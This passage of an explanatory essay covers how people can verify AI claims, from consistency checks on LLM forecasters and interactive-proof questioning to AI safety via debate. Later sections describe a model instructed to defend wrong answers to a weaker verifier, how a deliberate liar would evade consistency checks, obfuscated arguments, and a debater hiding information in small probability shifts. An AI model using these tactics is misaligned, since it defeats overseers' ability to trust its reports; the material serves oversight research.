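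Some philosophers think that there are moral facts, and others think that "should" expresses an attitude, so claims about what people should do are neither true nor false. If the second group is right, no encoding of these claims is possible, with polynomials or without, because completeness and soundness error both depend on which claims are true and would be undefined. If there are moral facts, an encoding could exist in principle, but it would have to start from an exact condition for the claim to be true, and people who believe in moral facts don't agree on one.

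One reply is to ask which of two answers is better, instead of whether an answer is true. The health service could compare paying for the drug with spending the same $1 million on blood-pressure checks. People who can't agree on what makes spending "fair" may still agree on which option is fairer, and a ranking is often enough to train an AI system. But this doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, since anyone who doubts that there are facts about what one should do can also doubt that there are facts about what is better. A ranking also can't show that both options are bad.

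The other reply is to define the standard as what a stated panel would say. The claim might become that at least 60% of the country's adults would approve the spending after reading a particular two-page summary. This has a definite answer whatever the truth about morality. It is also about an aggregate, and the verifier can collect its own data by asking people. With 921 randomly chosen adults, the verifier can distinguish 60% approval from 50% with at most a 1% chance of error either way. In this respect the claim is easier to check than the company's claim about strokes.

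A prover becomes useful when a conclusion depends on thousands of such verdicts, provided that the conclusion would survive some wrong ones.

However, the panel's verdict may not be what people wanted to know, because a majority can approve of something unjust, as majorities often have. An ideal panel, whose members know all the relevant facts and have thought about them for years, would give a verdict that is more credible as a moral standard. But nobody can poll that panel, so the verifier would lose access to the source.

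Combining the two replies can also fail, because a panel's preferences can be circular, like the hiring manager's, even if each member's are consistent. Suppose a panel of three ranks a drug, a screening programme and a new clinic. One member ranks them in that order, another prefers screening, then the clinic, then the drug, and the third prefers the clinic, then the drug, then screening. Two of the three then prefer the drug to screening, two prefer screening to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the drug.

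### Verdicts that depend on the wording

The company could write in the summary that the drug cuts strokes by 30%, or that it lowers the risk from 10% to 7%. A critic could write that about 970 of every 1,000 patients who take it are no better off. All three descriptions fit the same trial, but a panel might approve the spending after reading one and reject it after reading another.

Some encodings are still possible. Once everyone has agreed on the exact wording, the panel's verdict is definite, and a protocol can use it if it asks the panel only the original questions. Finding a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate is much harder. The verdict can change with the wording even when the drug's price and effects stay the same, so a formula would have to take the wording into account too. There are vastly more possible wordings than relevant facts about the drug.

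A dishonest prover that writes the questions will pick the wording that helps it most. The parties can limit this by having the company and its critics each write a summary, giving each summary to half of the panel, and using the combined result as the standard.

### Meanings that nobody has settled yet

Suppose the law requires drug prices to be "reasonable". Courts have ruled on some cases, but none has considered a drug that prevents strokes and also causes depression. There may not yet be an answer to whether $1,000 is a reasonable price for it. In that case, there is no verdict to encode until a court rules, whether or not the encoding uses polynomials. This obstacle doesn't affect cases that courts have already settled.

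An encoding can name a court or panel to decide cases it leaves open as they come up. Each answer can then affect the next one, because courts try to follow their earlier rulings. A court that has just accepted $1,000 for one drug may accept $1,200 for a similar one, although it would have rejected $1,200 if that case had come first. The theorems about oracles assume that an answer depends only on the question. The court's answers also depend on the order of the questions, so a prover that controls the order can influence the verdicts without lying.

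New panel members who don't know about the earlier rulings could decide each case. Their answers would no longer depend on the order of the cases, but two nearly identical drugs might get different rulings, which many people would consider unreasonable in itself.

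## Do errors in plain-language arguments show up under repeated questioning?

When nobody can encode a claim about a drug or a contract, a verifier can still ask the prover many questions and check whether the answers agree. This can work because plain language is redundant. For example, a drug trial report might give the size of each dose, the daily total and the amount each patient took in a month, and these three figures must be consistent. This redundancy is the closest thing plain language has to an error-amplifying encoding.

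Suppose a true report has 300 sentences. One says that patients took 20 mg twice a day, another that the daily total was 40 mg, and a third that each patient took 1,200 mg in 30 days. If the author mistakenly types 30 mg in the first sentence, it contradicts the other two, and a careful reader can notice this without knowing anything else about the trial. But a dishonest author can change all three figures, to 30, 60 and 1,800 mg. The new report is as coherent as the old one and differs from it in only 1% of its sentences.

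In a code, any two valid texts differ in a large share of positions. Plain language doesn't guarantee this, so a verifier who compares ten random sentences of the false report with the trial's records will miss all three changed figures about 90% of the time. Questioning would be as powerful as an encoding if two coherent reports with different doses had to disagree on a large share of the questions a verifier might ask.

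A verifier who compares a plain-language report only with itself will never find errors that are consistent with the rest of the report. For example, a report that wrongly gives a dose as 30 mg throughout breaks no rule of English or arithmetic. In a formal proof, the rules of logic exclude every complete proof of a false claim, however coherent it looks.

### Forecasts that ought to agree

Forecasts are good for studying consistency because the rules of probability specify exactly which answers should agree, and nobody knows yet which answers are right. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested language models on ten such rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. They measured each violation by the profit that someone betting against the forecasts could guarantee. A model failed a check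 if its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving an event and its opposite a total probability of 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites 58% of the time on questions from forecasting websites.

More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. However, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, even though its answers give no information about the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to make them more consistent with each other. It became more consistent on the rules it was adjusted for, but not reliably more accurate.

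More recent models still break these rules. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B breaks the rule about opposites by 0.12 when it states its probabilities in words, and by 0.29 when researchers read them from the first token of its answer.

When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. The second can't be more likely than the first. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change made it wrong.

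Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of removing such clashes from a GPT-5.1 system's forecasts on 1,587 questions. The system could search the web. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

| Method | Inconsistency removed | Change in forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts | 100% | 4.0% more |
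| Make the smallest change that removes every clash | 100% | 2.8% less |
| Train a language model on the outcomes of past questions | 82–90% | 9.3% less |

The trained model left some clashes in place and was still the most accurate. It could also read the reasoning behind each forecast, and without that reasoning the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from weighing the evidence for each answer, which the clash only prompted the model to do. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which forecasters trained on outcomes, not on consistency, also became more consistent. Accuracy seems to lead to consistency more reliably than the reverse.

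### Mistakes that never vary

The simplest form of questioning is to ask the same question again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked language models 15 more times each question they had answered wrongly. They counted a mistake as self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent mistakes, or slightly more.

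A detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers is no use against self-consistent mistakes. A detector's score is how often it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing scores 50%. A leading detector of this kind scored 82% to 92% on mistakes that varied between answers, but only 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones.

Asking a different model exposes more errors than asking the same model again. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1-70B consistently gave that answer on only 9.6%. These models are small by today's standards, and models trained on similar data may share more of their mistakes.

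A model's answers can also be consistent because they rest on the same misunderstanding every time. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce, for instance, an example of a medical concept, and later to judge whether their example fit the concept. They then tested the models on clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed that AI systems make mistakes. The more self-consistent models also reproduced more of the mistakes. This is an association among ten models, so it doesn't establish that consistency makes a model less safe, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as an independent check.

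### Equations and single steps

Random checks work very well on the algebra in an argument. The false equation $(x+1)^2=x^2+1$ holds only at $x=0$, so trying any other number will expose it. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) applies this kind of check to ordinary written reasoning. While a model works on a problem, a program picks out each statement that two expressions are equal, substitutes sample numbers and compares the two sides. If they differ, the program interrupts the model, points out the mismatch and lets it continue. A check takes about 25 milliseconds and doesn't need a second AI.

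On 2,700 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of three open-weight models from 62.4% to 68.0%, from 45.2% to 48.2% and from 23.4% to 24.8%. The weakest model gained least because the program flagged only about 22% of its answers, although 77% were wrong. At least seven in ten of its wrong answers therefore contained no equation that failed a check.

The program can't detect that a model has misread the problem, chosen a bad strategy or made a mistake in a sentence without an equation. It also skips definitions such as "dose = 30 mg", because they introduce a value and there is nothing to compare it with. In the false trial report, it would confirm that 2 × 30 = 60 and 30 × 60 = 1,800.

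Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, studied arguments that are nearly formal. They gave 24 models a notation for logical proofs that is simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and asked them to write, check and repair proofs. A program located the first real error in each proof. The models, including the best ones, often wrote a false step that they rejected when shown it by itself.

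This suggests that a verifier can find many mistakes by taking each step out of the argument and asking about it in a new conversation. But if only one step in a thousand is false, a verifier who asks about just a few will probably miss it. Unlike a step in formal logic, a sentence can also change meaning when it is taken out of the argument, because the meaning of a word like "tender" depends on context.

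### How much evidence is a passed check?

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person who has repeatedly questioned an AI system and found nothing wrong has done enough to accept its claim. In their protocol, a language model is the prover and a person is the verifier. The claim stays fixed, and the number of rounds is limited. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out.

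Anyone who wants to apply the protocol has to supply two numbers:

- The false-pass bound $q$ is the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, whatever the model answers.
- The execution bound $c$ is the smallest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes the check as the person actually performs it:

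$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

The person starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar q$ after every passed check. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person accepts once the score reaches 20.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works against any prover, including one that adapts its answers to the conversation. If the claim is false, each round is like a bet that is fair at best. A gambler who starts with $1 and takes only such bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however they decide when to stop.

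A second theorem covers true claims and uses one more number, $a$, the smallest chance that an honest model answers a question adequately. If passing $K$ checks is enough for acceptance, and $a$ and $c$ are the same in every round, a true claim is accepted with probability at least $(ac)^K$. Requiring more checks therefore protects better against false claims but gives true claims more chances to fail.

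The main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. With ten sessions, the claim breaks into 100 requirements. Ten cover speaker and room availability, and the other 90 come from checking each of the 45 pairs of sessions for a shared speaker and for a shared room. The organizer picks one requirement at random and compares the times. With $J$ requirements, a schedule with a conflict fails this check with probability at least $1/J$.

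For $J=100$, twenty perfect checks find a single conflict only about 18% of the time. If the organizer gets 90% of checks right, it takes 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20. The guaranteed chance that a conflict-free schedule passes all 332 checks is below one in a quadrillion, because one mistake by the organizer can end the review. Going through all 100 requirements once would be much better.

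The organizer may also want to follow up on suspicious answers. Zhang and colleagues allow this if the organizer still picks a random requirement with some fixed probability in each round, but only the random checks have a known chance of finding a conflict. If an average of one round in five is random, the organizer needs 1,663 passes. Follow-up questions might reveal a conflict much sooner, but nobody knows how likely that is against a prover that steers the conversation.

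### One wrong entry in a matrix

In the same framework, a person can check the product of two large tables of numbers with five questions. The check is due to Rusins Freivalds, who published it in 1977. Suppose a model claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\10&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry should be 4. The verifier tosses a coin for each column of the answer and adds up the columns that come up heads. To find what this sum should be without computing the whole product, it writes the tosses as a list, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, then multiplies the second original matrix by the list and the first matrix by the result. If only the second column comes up heads, the claimed answer gives (2, 5) and the original matrices give (2, 4), so the verifier detects the error. The sums also differ if both columns come up heads.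 The verifier misses the error only if the second column comes up tails, which happens half the time.

Errors can cancel each other out, but in at most half of the coin-toss outcomes. If the other coin tosses are fixed, adding a column that contains an error changes the total error, so the total can't be zero both with and without that column. A wrong product of any size therefore fails the check with probability at least 1/2.

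Here is how the two checks compare for a schedule with 1,000 requirements and for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, if the person makes no mistakes:

| | Schedule | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest chance that one check finds an error | 0.1% | 50% |
| After 5 checks | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| After 20 checks | 2.0% | 99.9999% |
| Passed checks needed to limit false acceptance to 5% | 2,995 | 5 |

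The matrix in this example has a million entries, so checking one entry at random would find a single error only once in a million tries. The sums of all possible sets of columns encode the matrix in a way that amplifies errors, because one wrong entry changes half of the sums. The verifier can compute any one of these sums from the original matrices in a few million steps, while ordinary multiplication takes a billion.

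A computer could also encode the schedule, since comparing times is arithmetic. But checking one random sum of a lawyer's verdicts on 1,000 clauses would require about 500 opinions, because a random sum includes about half the verdicts.

Even the matrix check depends on how reliable the person is. If the person gets only 90% of checks right, acceptance takes six passes instead of five, and the guaranteed chance that a correct product passes all six is only 53%. Zhang and colleagues also describe a case in which several small checks are more reliable than one large one. They assume that a person multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices directly gets the right result about 94% of the time, which is too low to meet a 5% limit on errors. Five of Freivalds' checks, each about 99% reliable because it is easier, keep the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 3.3%. These reliability figures are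 illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how well people carry out such checks.

### Language models in both roles

Most questions people ask an AI have neither a complete list of requirements nor a useful algebraic structure. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested whether questioning still helps, using language models as both prover and verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. If questioning works, answers that the verifier accepts and the prover never changes should be right more often than the rest.

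They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many subjects.

| Test | Prover | Verifier | Correct if accepted unchanged | Correct otherwise | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 52.2% | +32 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | +35 |
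| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | +7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | +28 |

On the science questions, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the Claude and GPT pairs. Zhang and colleagues give an even larger gap of 42 points for the Claude pair. On the harder test, Haiku, in the same Claude pair, accepted 32% of the wrong first answers without a change but only 25% of the right ones. This difference is small enough to be luck, so the safest reading is that Haiku's verdict carried no information.

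Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and let through those it couldn't assess at all. The much stronger pair kept a large gap on the same questions, which fits this explanation, although both prover and verifier had changed. If this explanation is right, questioning fails when the verifier knows far too little about the subject, which is when it is most needed for oversight.

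Questioning was not clearly better than repetition either. When Sonnet answered each science question eight times, it gave the same answer every time on 72% of them, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Haiku accepted a larger share, 77%, but only 84.2% were right. The two methods catch different mistakes, though. When Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times, 96.3% of the answers Haiku accepted were right, compared with 77.1% of those it did not accept.

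### Mistakes and lies

In all these experiments the prover was meant to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the right answers to the science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. The difference could be due to chance.

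These rates are lower than the 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted, but this doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch. Sonnet makes honest mistakes mainly on hard questions, where Haiku is also likely to struggle, but it had to lie about easy ones too. Also, nobody had trained Sonnet to deceive Haiku or let it practise. In another experiment by Sedoc and colleagues, a prover had up to six attempts to get an answer accepted. A liar with an independent 9.1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in six attempts about 44% of the time.

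An accidental mistake often contradicts another part of the report because the model didn't plan for it. For example, the model may give the daily dose as 30 mg in one place and 40 mg in another. Such mistakes are common, and consistency checks are good at finding them. But a model can also misread the dose at the start and calculate everything else from it. The report is then as coherent as a deliberate lie, and a fresh attempt will reveal the problem only if the model reads the dose correctly that time.

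A deliberate liar can choose the falsehood that conflicts with the fewest other facts. The verifier could question several copies of the prover separately, or rewind it so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. This catches a prover that makes up its story as it goes along. It doesn't help against one that settled on a false figure of 30 mg beforehand, because every copy can calculate a matching daily total from that figure.

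In the sumcheck protocol, a prover who lies once almost always has to lie again. But in the trial report, 297 of the 300 sentences are true whichever dose the patients took, so someone lying about the dose can answer nearly every question honestly.

Training models to be consistent could make this worse. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency checks may learn to pass them without becoming more accurate. Its remaining mistakes would then be consistent with its other answers, and passing a check would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it is today.

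The verifier can improve its chances with information that the prover doesn't control. If the hospital's pharmacy keeps its own records, the number of tablets it handed out will not match a dose of 30 mg. An experienced reviewer will also check the most important figures first, such as the dose, instead of picking sentences at random. However, the prover can anticipate this and put the falsehood somewhere that seems unimportant, or in an argument whose flaw nobody can find even if they suspect one.

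## Can a second, opposing AI replace the missing encoding?

A lawyer searching 200 clauses for the one that is unfair would save a lot of time if someone who had already found it pointed it out. In a debate, a second AI has the job of pointing out the flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Here, the AI that defends a claim is called the proponent and the AI that attacks it is called the critic. The critic wins if it can show the judge a false step in the proponent's argument.

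The sumcheck protocol spreads an error over so many points that a random check is likely to find it. A debate relies on the critic to find the error instead of spreading it, so nobody has to encode the argument.

Irving and colleagues tested a very simple debate in which the judge, like the one in Guan and colleagues' experiment, was a digit classifier that saw only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels. Competing AIs can therefore pick out informative parts of an input, although finding an informative pixel is much easier than finding a subtle flaw in an argument.

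### A million steps and one judgment

Suppose a company has a million contracts and wants to know how much it owes under them. The procedure is to go through the contracts in order, get a lawyer's opinion on what the company owes under each, and add the amount to a running total. The proponent says the total is $81,204,000, and the critic says this is wrong.

The proponent now states the running total after 500,000 contracts. If the final total is false, at least one half of the calculation contains an error, and the critic says which. The proponent then gives the total at the middle of that half, and so on:

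| Contracts in dispute | Proponent's total at the midpoint | Critic's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | $40,310,000 | second half |
| 500,001 to 1,000,000 | $60,950,000 | first half |
| 500,001 to 750,000 | $50,700,000 | first half |
| 500,001 to 625,000 | $45,480,000 | second half |

After about 20 halvings, a single contract is left. By then the proponent has said that the total was $50,113,000 before contract 617,204 and $50,117,000 after it, which implies that the company owes $4,000 under that contract. The lawyer reads the contract and finds that the company owes nothing under it, so the critic wins.

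If the proponent's totals are all correct, the critic can't win, because whichever halves it picks, the debate ends at a contract that the proponent has described correctly.

A verifier that guessed which half to check at each step might find the contract with the error only once in a million tries. The critic can do better because it can compare the proponent's running totals with its own, but to calculate its own, it has to predict what the lawyer would say about each contract.

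### Why debate works with any oracle

The lawyer in this example judged an ordinary contract and never had to give a value at a random field point.

Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle any claim in PSPACE if both sides play as well as possible. Every such claim can take the form

$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2\cdots\; H(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots),$$

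where $H$ is a condition that the judge can check. The proponent chooses each $x$, and the critic chooses each $y$. If the claim is true, the proponent always has a choice that keeps it winning, and if it is false, the critic does. The judge checks $H$ once, for the choices they actually made. If $H$ depends on an oracle, the judge asks the oracle an ordinary question, so the proof works for every oracle.

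This result is much older than the field of AI safety. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* traces it to 1976 work by Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer.

Debate also lets Merlin convince Arthur that the herald would reject every seating of the knights. Arthur can ask a rival magician, who is as powerful as Merlin and wants to prove him wrong, for a seating that the herald accepts. If the rival can't produce one, Arthur can believe Merlin.

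### Questioning separate copies

Halving requires the proponent to summarize the state at the midpoint, such as by giving a running total. Some claims are about objects so large that no such summary exists. NEXP is the class of claims that have a proof when true, though the proof may be exponentially long. For example, a short rule might generate a formula with $2^{100}$ variables, and the proponent might claim that some assignment satisfies it, even though that assignment would be too long for anyone to write down.

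Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a remedy called cross-examination, which lets a debater question separate copies of its opponent. The critic names one clause of the formula and asks three copies of the proponent for the values of the clause's three variables, one per copy. The judge checks whether these values satisfy the clause. A copy that is told only which variable to report can't adjust its answer to suit the clause. The proponent's answers to all possible questions therefore form one fixed assignment. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the critic can name a clause that this one violates.

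With cross-examination, debate reaches all of NEXP. The methods that rely on polynomials each have a counterpart that relies on opponents and works with any oracle:

| Class of claims | With polynomials | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two opponents |
| NEXP | Two provers who may be in league but can't communicate | Two opponents who can question copies of each other |
| RE | Two provers who share quantum entanglement | Two opponents who can refer to places in an unlimited table |

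RE contains every claim that a computer would confirm, given enough time, if the claim is true. Its row is only of theoretical interest because no real AI has unlimited memory.

### Debaters with limited computing power

All these theorems allow the debaters unlimited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols for debaters that run in polynomial time. In the simplest one, the proponent writes out every step of a computation, the critic names one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation takes $T$ steps, an honest debater needs on the order of $T\log T$ steps, and the number of human judgments does not depend on $T$.

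For a 200-clause contract, the proponent predicts the lawyer's verdict on each clause. The critic names a prediction it disputes, and the lawyer reads that clause. The single-prover protocols for robust computations would need more than 400 checks for the same contract.

The protocol works only if the proponent can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and both debaters can predict those judgments accurately. The outcome also depends on one opinion, so if the lawyer misreads the disputed clause, the wrong side wins.

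People often disagree about such questions, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat judgments as probabilities. In their example, an AI reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude those with clearly flawed methods. The proponent might report a 75% chance that a person would see such a flaw in a given study. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks a number of people, and the proponent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

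This version also requires the computation to be $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each answer changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgments needed grows with $K^2$. For a contract that needs all 200 clauses to be fair, $K$ can be as high as 200, which makes $K^2$ 40,000. Fragile arguments therefore require many human judgments again when those judgments are uncertain.

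The published constants also make the procedure impractical. Even with $K=1$, they require about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, though the theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

Because the judge accepts any probability that is close enough, some distortions are too small for the critic to challenge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a proponent can use this margin to convey information unrelated to the claim while the verdict stays correct. The proponent shifts each reported probability slightly up or down, and the amount the judge could learn from these shifts can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest that the critic should also look for small biases that persist over many rounds.

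### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits a judge has to read, including bits of the question itself. Suppose a circuit with $m$ gates computes the answer. The proponent writes down the value of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, its value and its two input values, which takes

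$$\log_2 m+3$$

bits. For a million gates, this is about 23.

The judge's procedure for a longer debate is also a circuit, so the debaters can argue about it in the same way. This leads to the main theorem, that the claims a judge can settle by reading $O(\log n)$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means the judge may also use a hint of polynomial length that is fixed for each question length.

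The paper puts the number of bits read for a million-bit input at about 20, whatever the claim. This is a little optimistic, because the theorem's bound depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If that circuit has $n^2$ gates for an $n$-bit input, the bound for a million-bit input is 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each after seeing the ones before it, can reach at most $2^\ell$ different positions over all possible debates. If the answer depends on every one of $n$ bits, the judge must be able to reach all $n$ positions, so $\ell$ is at least $\log_2 n$.

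Not counting the question itself, the judge needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the debate. Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor proved this for all of PSPACE in the 1990s. In Drucker's version, the debaters must use an error-amplifying encoding for their messages, so that if the claim is false, the critic can make the transcript differ in many places from every transcript the judge would accept. The proponent then adds a proof, in a form suitable for spot-checks, that the judge would accept the transcript.

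With that combination, the problem with oracles returns. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) studies debates in which the judge may use randomness but reads at most on the order of $n^k$ bits of the debate, for some fixed $k$. For almost every oracle, these debates can't decide every problem in NP, let alone PSPACE. If the judge may read the whole debate, which can have any polynomial length, then debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with every oracle.

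The restricted debates fail, as encoded proofs do with an oracle, because the judge may be unable to read the whole decisive question. This is a mild limitation for a lawyer, who can learn from a few bits which clause is in dispute but has to read the clause in full anyway. But it means that the logarithmic bound can't hold for every oracle. It is still unknown how many bits are needed when debates involve human judgment, or when the debaters' computing power is limited.

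### Flaws that neither side can find

In the cases so far, the critic has known where the error is. But a proponent can make an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If $p$ is an odd prime, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by $p$ always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests work on numbers with hundreds of digits, even when nobody can find their factors.

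Now suppose the proponent claims that such a number is prime, and argues as follows:

1. It has no prime factor below $X$.
2. It has no prime factor above $X$ other than itself.

The critic knows that at least one of these statements is false, but it can't tell which without learning something about the factors. If it guesses, the proponent can split the range again. Only a critic that could factor the number would reliably reach the false step.

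Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They worried more about what happened when people debated physics problems, such as how an iceberg floats or how a ball swings on a string. Dishonest debaters could construct long arguments for wrong answers, and the only apparent way to find the flaw was to check every step.

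The debater chose a related statement that would certainly or probably be true if their answer was right, and had about a 50% chance of being true if it was wrong. They argued for this statement, used it to support their answer, and repeated this for many rounds. A wrong answer then rested on several false statements, and the debater didn't know which statements were false.

Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. In both cases, one debater says an error is unlikely, the other says there is probably one somewhere, and almost every step the judge looks at is fine. In one honest physics argument, about 30 statements made up less than half of the tree of supporting statements, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a statement to favour the honest side.

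Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to check or so robust that only many flaws could make it wrong. The critic is therefore no better at handling obfuscated arguments than a reader who picks 100 of a report's 10,000 statements to check.

### When nobody can write out the whole argument

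Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem because the critic can check every step itself. But an AI may reach a conclusion in far fewer steps than it would need to explain that conclusion to a person. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this with a second oracle, which answers questions that people can't judge directly.

Suppose an AI's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain. The full explanation has a million steps. In a recursive debate, the proponent writes out the original 1,000, the critic picks one, and the proponent explains only that one, so the proponent writes 2,000 steps. However, a dishonest proponent can include steps whose truth neither AI knows, and the critic then doesn't know which one to pick.

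One suggested remedy is for the critic to test whether the proponent can answer questions of that kind. In the example with primes, the critic could multiply two large primes of its choosing and ask a fresh copy of the proponent where the factors are. The critic knows the answer, so it can expose a copy that falsely claims to know it. The test fails for some other questions, such as certain puzzles based on hash functions, because nobody can create a convincing puzzle together with its solution.

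### Probabilities in place of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* asks the critic to estimate how likely each statement is to be true, instead of requiring it to name a false one. The proponent then picks a statement and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen statement, and in the last round a person's judgment settles who was right. The proponent gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the critic's error, and gains more for a larger error.

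Suppose the proponent divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains the smallest factor. Neither side knows which range does, so the critic gives each a 10% chance of containing it. The proponent probably picks a range without the factor, where the critic's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the proponent splits that range into ten, the next estimate is off by about one point, so the proponent gains very little by hiding the flaw.

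The paper proves that for every proponent there is a critic that keeps a dishonest proponent's average gain small. If each statement splits into $q$ smaller ones, the critic needs more computing power than the proponent by a factor that grows roughly as $2^{2q}$. This factor is about a million for $q=10$ and a trillion for $q=20$, so the protocol needs a small $q$.

Nobody can build the critic by following the proof, because the construction uses the true answers at every stage. The theorem shows only that a suitable critic exists, and developers would have to find it through training.

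A dishonest critic can make an honest proponent's claim look doubtful by slightly understating the probability of each statement it depends on. Suppose the claim needs ten statements, all of them true. If the critic gives each a 93% chance and treats them as independent, the claim appears to have only a 48% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only seven points, so the proponent gains little by challenging any one of them.

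The protocol therefore requires stability. For some $\varepsilon$ and some $\rho$ below 1, changing the probability of every statement by less than $\varepsilon$ must change the probability of the conclusion by less than $\rho\varepsilon$. An argument that needs ten statements to be true at once fails this condition, but a majority vote of 11 statements can satisfy it. If all 11 are true and the critic gives each an independent 90% probability of being true, the conclusion has a 99.97% probability.

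The proponent of a false claim loses on average whether or not the argument is stable. Stability matters only for true claims, because an honest proponent with an unstable argument may lose. Such losses make the protocol less useful but not less safe.

The paper also suggests making arguments stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each judgment and taking a majority. This affects safety because the pieces may share a mistake. The protocol can't check that they are independent, so someone has to establish that separately.

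### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The proponent splits its claim into smaller statements and says which are true. If the critic objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of these answers, the proponent loses. Otherwise the critic picks one statement at random, and the debate continues with that one.

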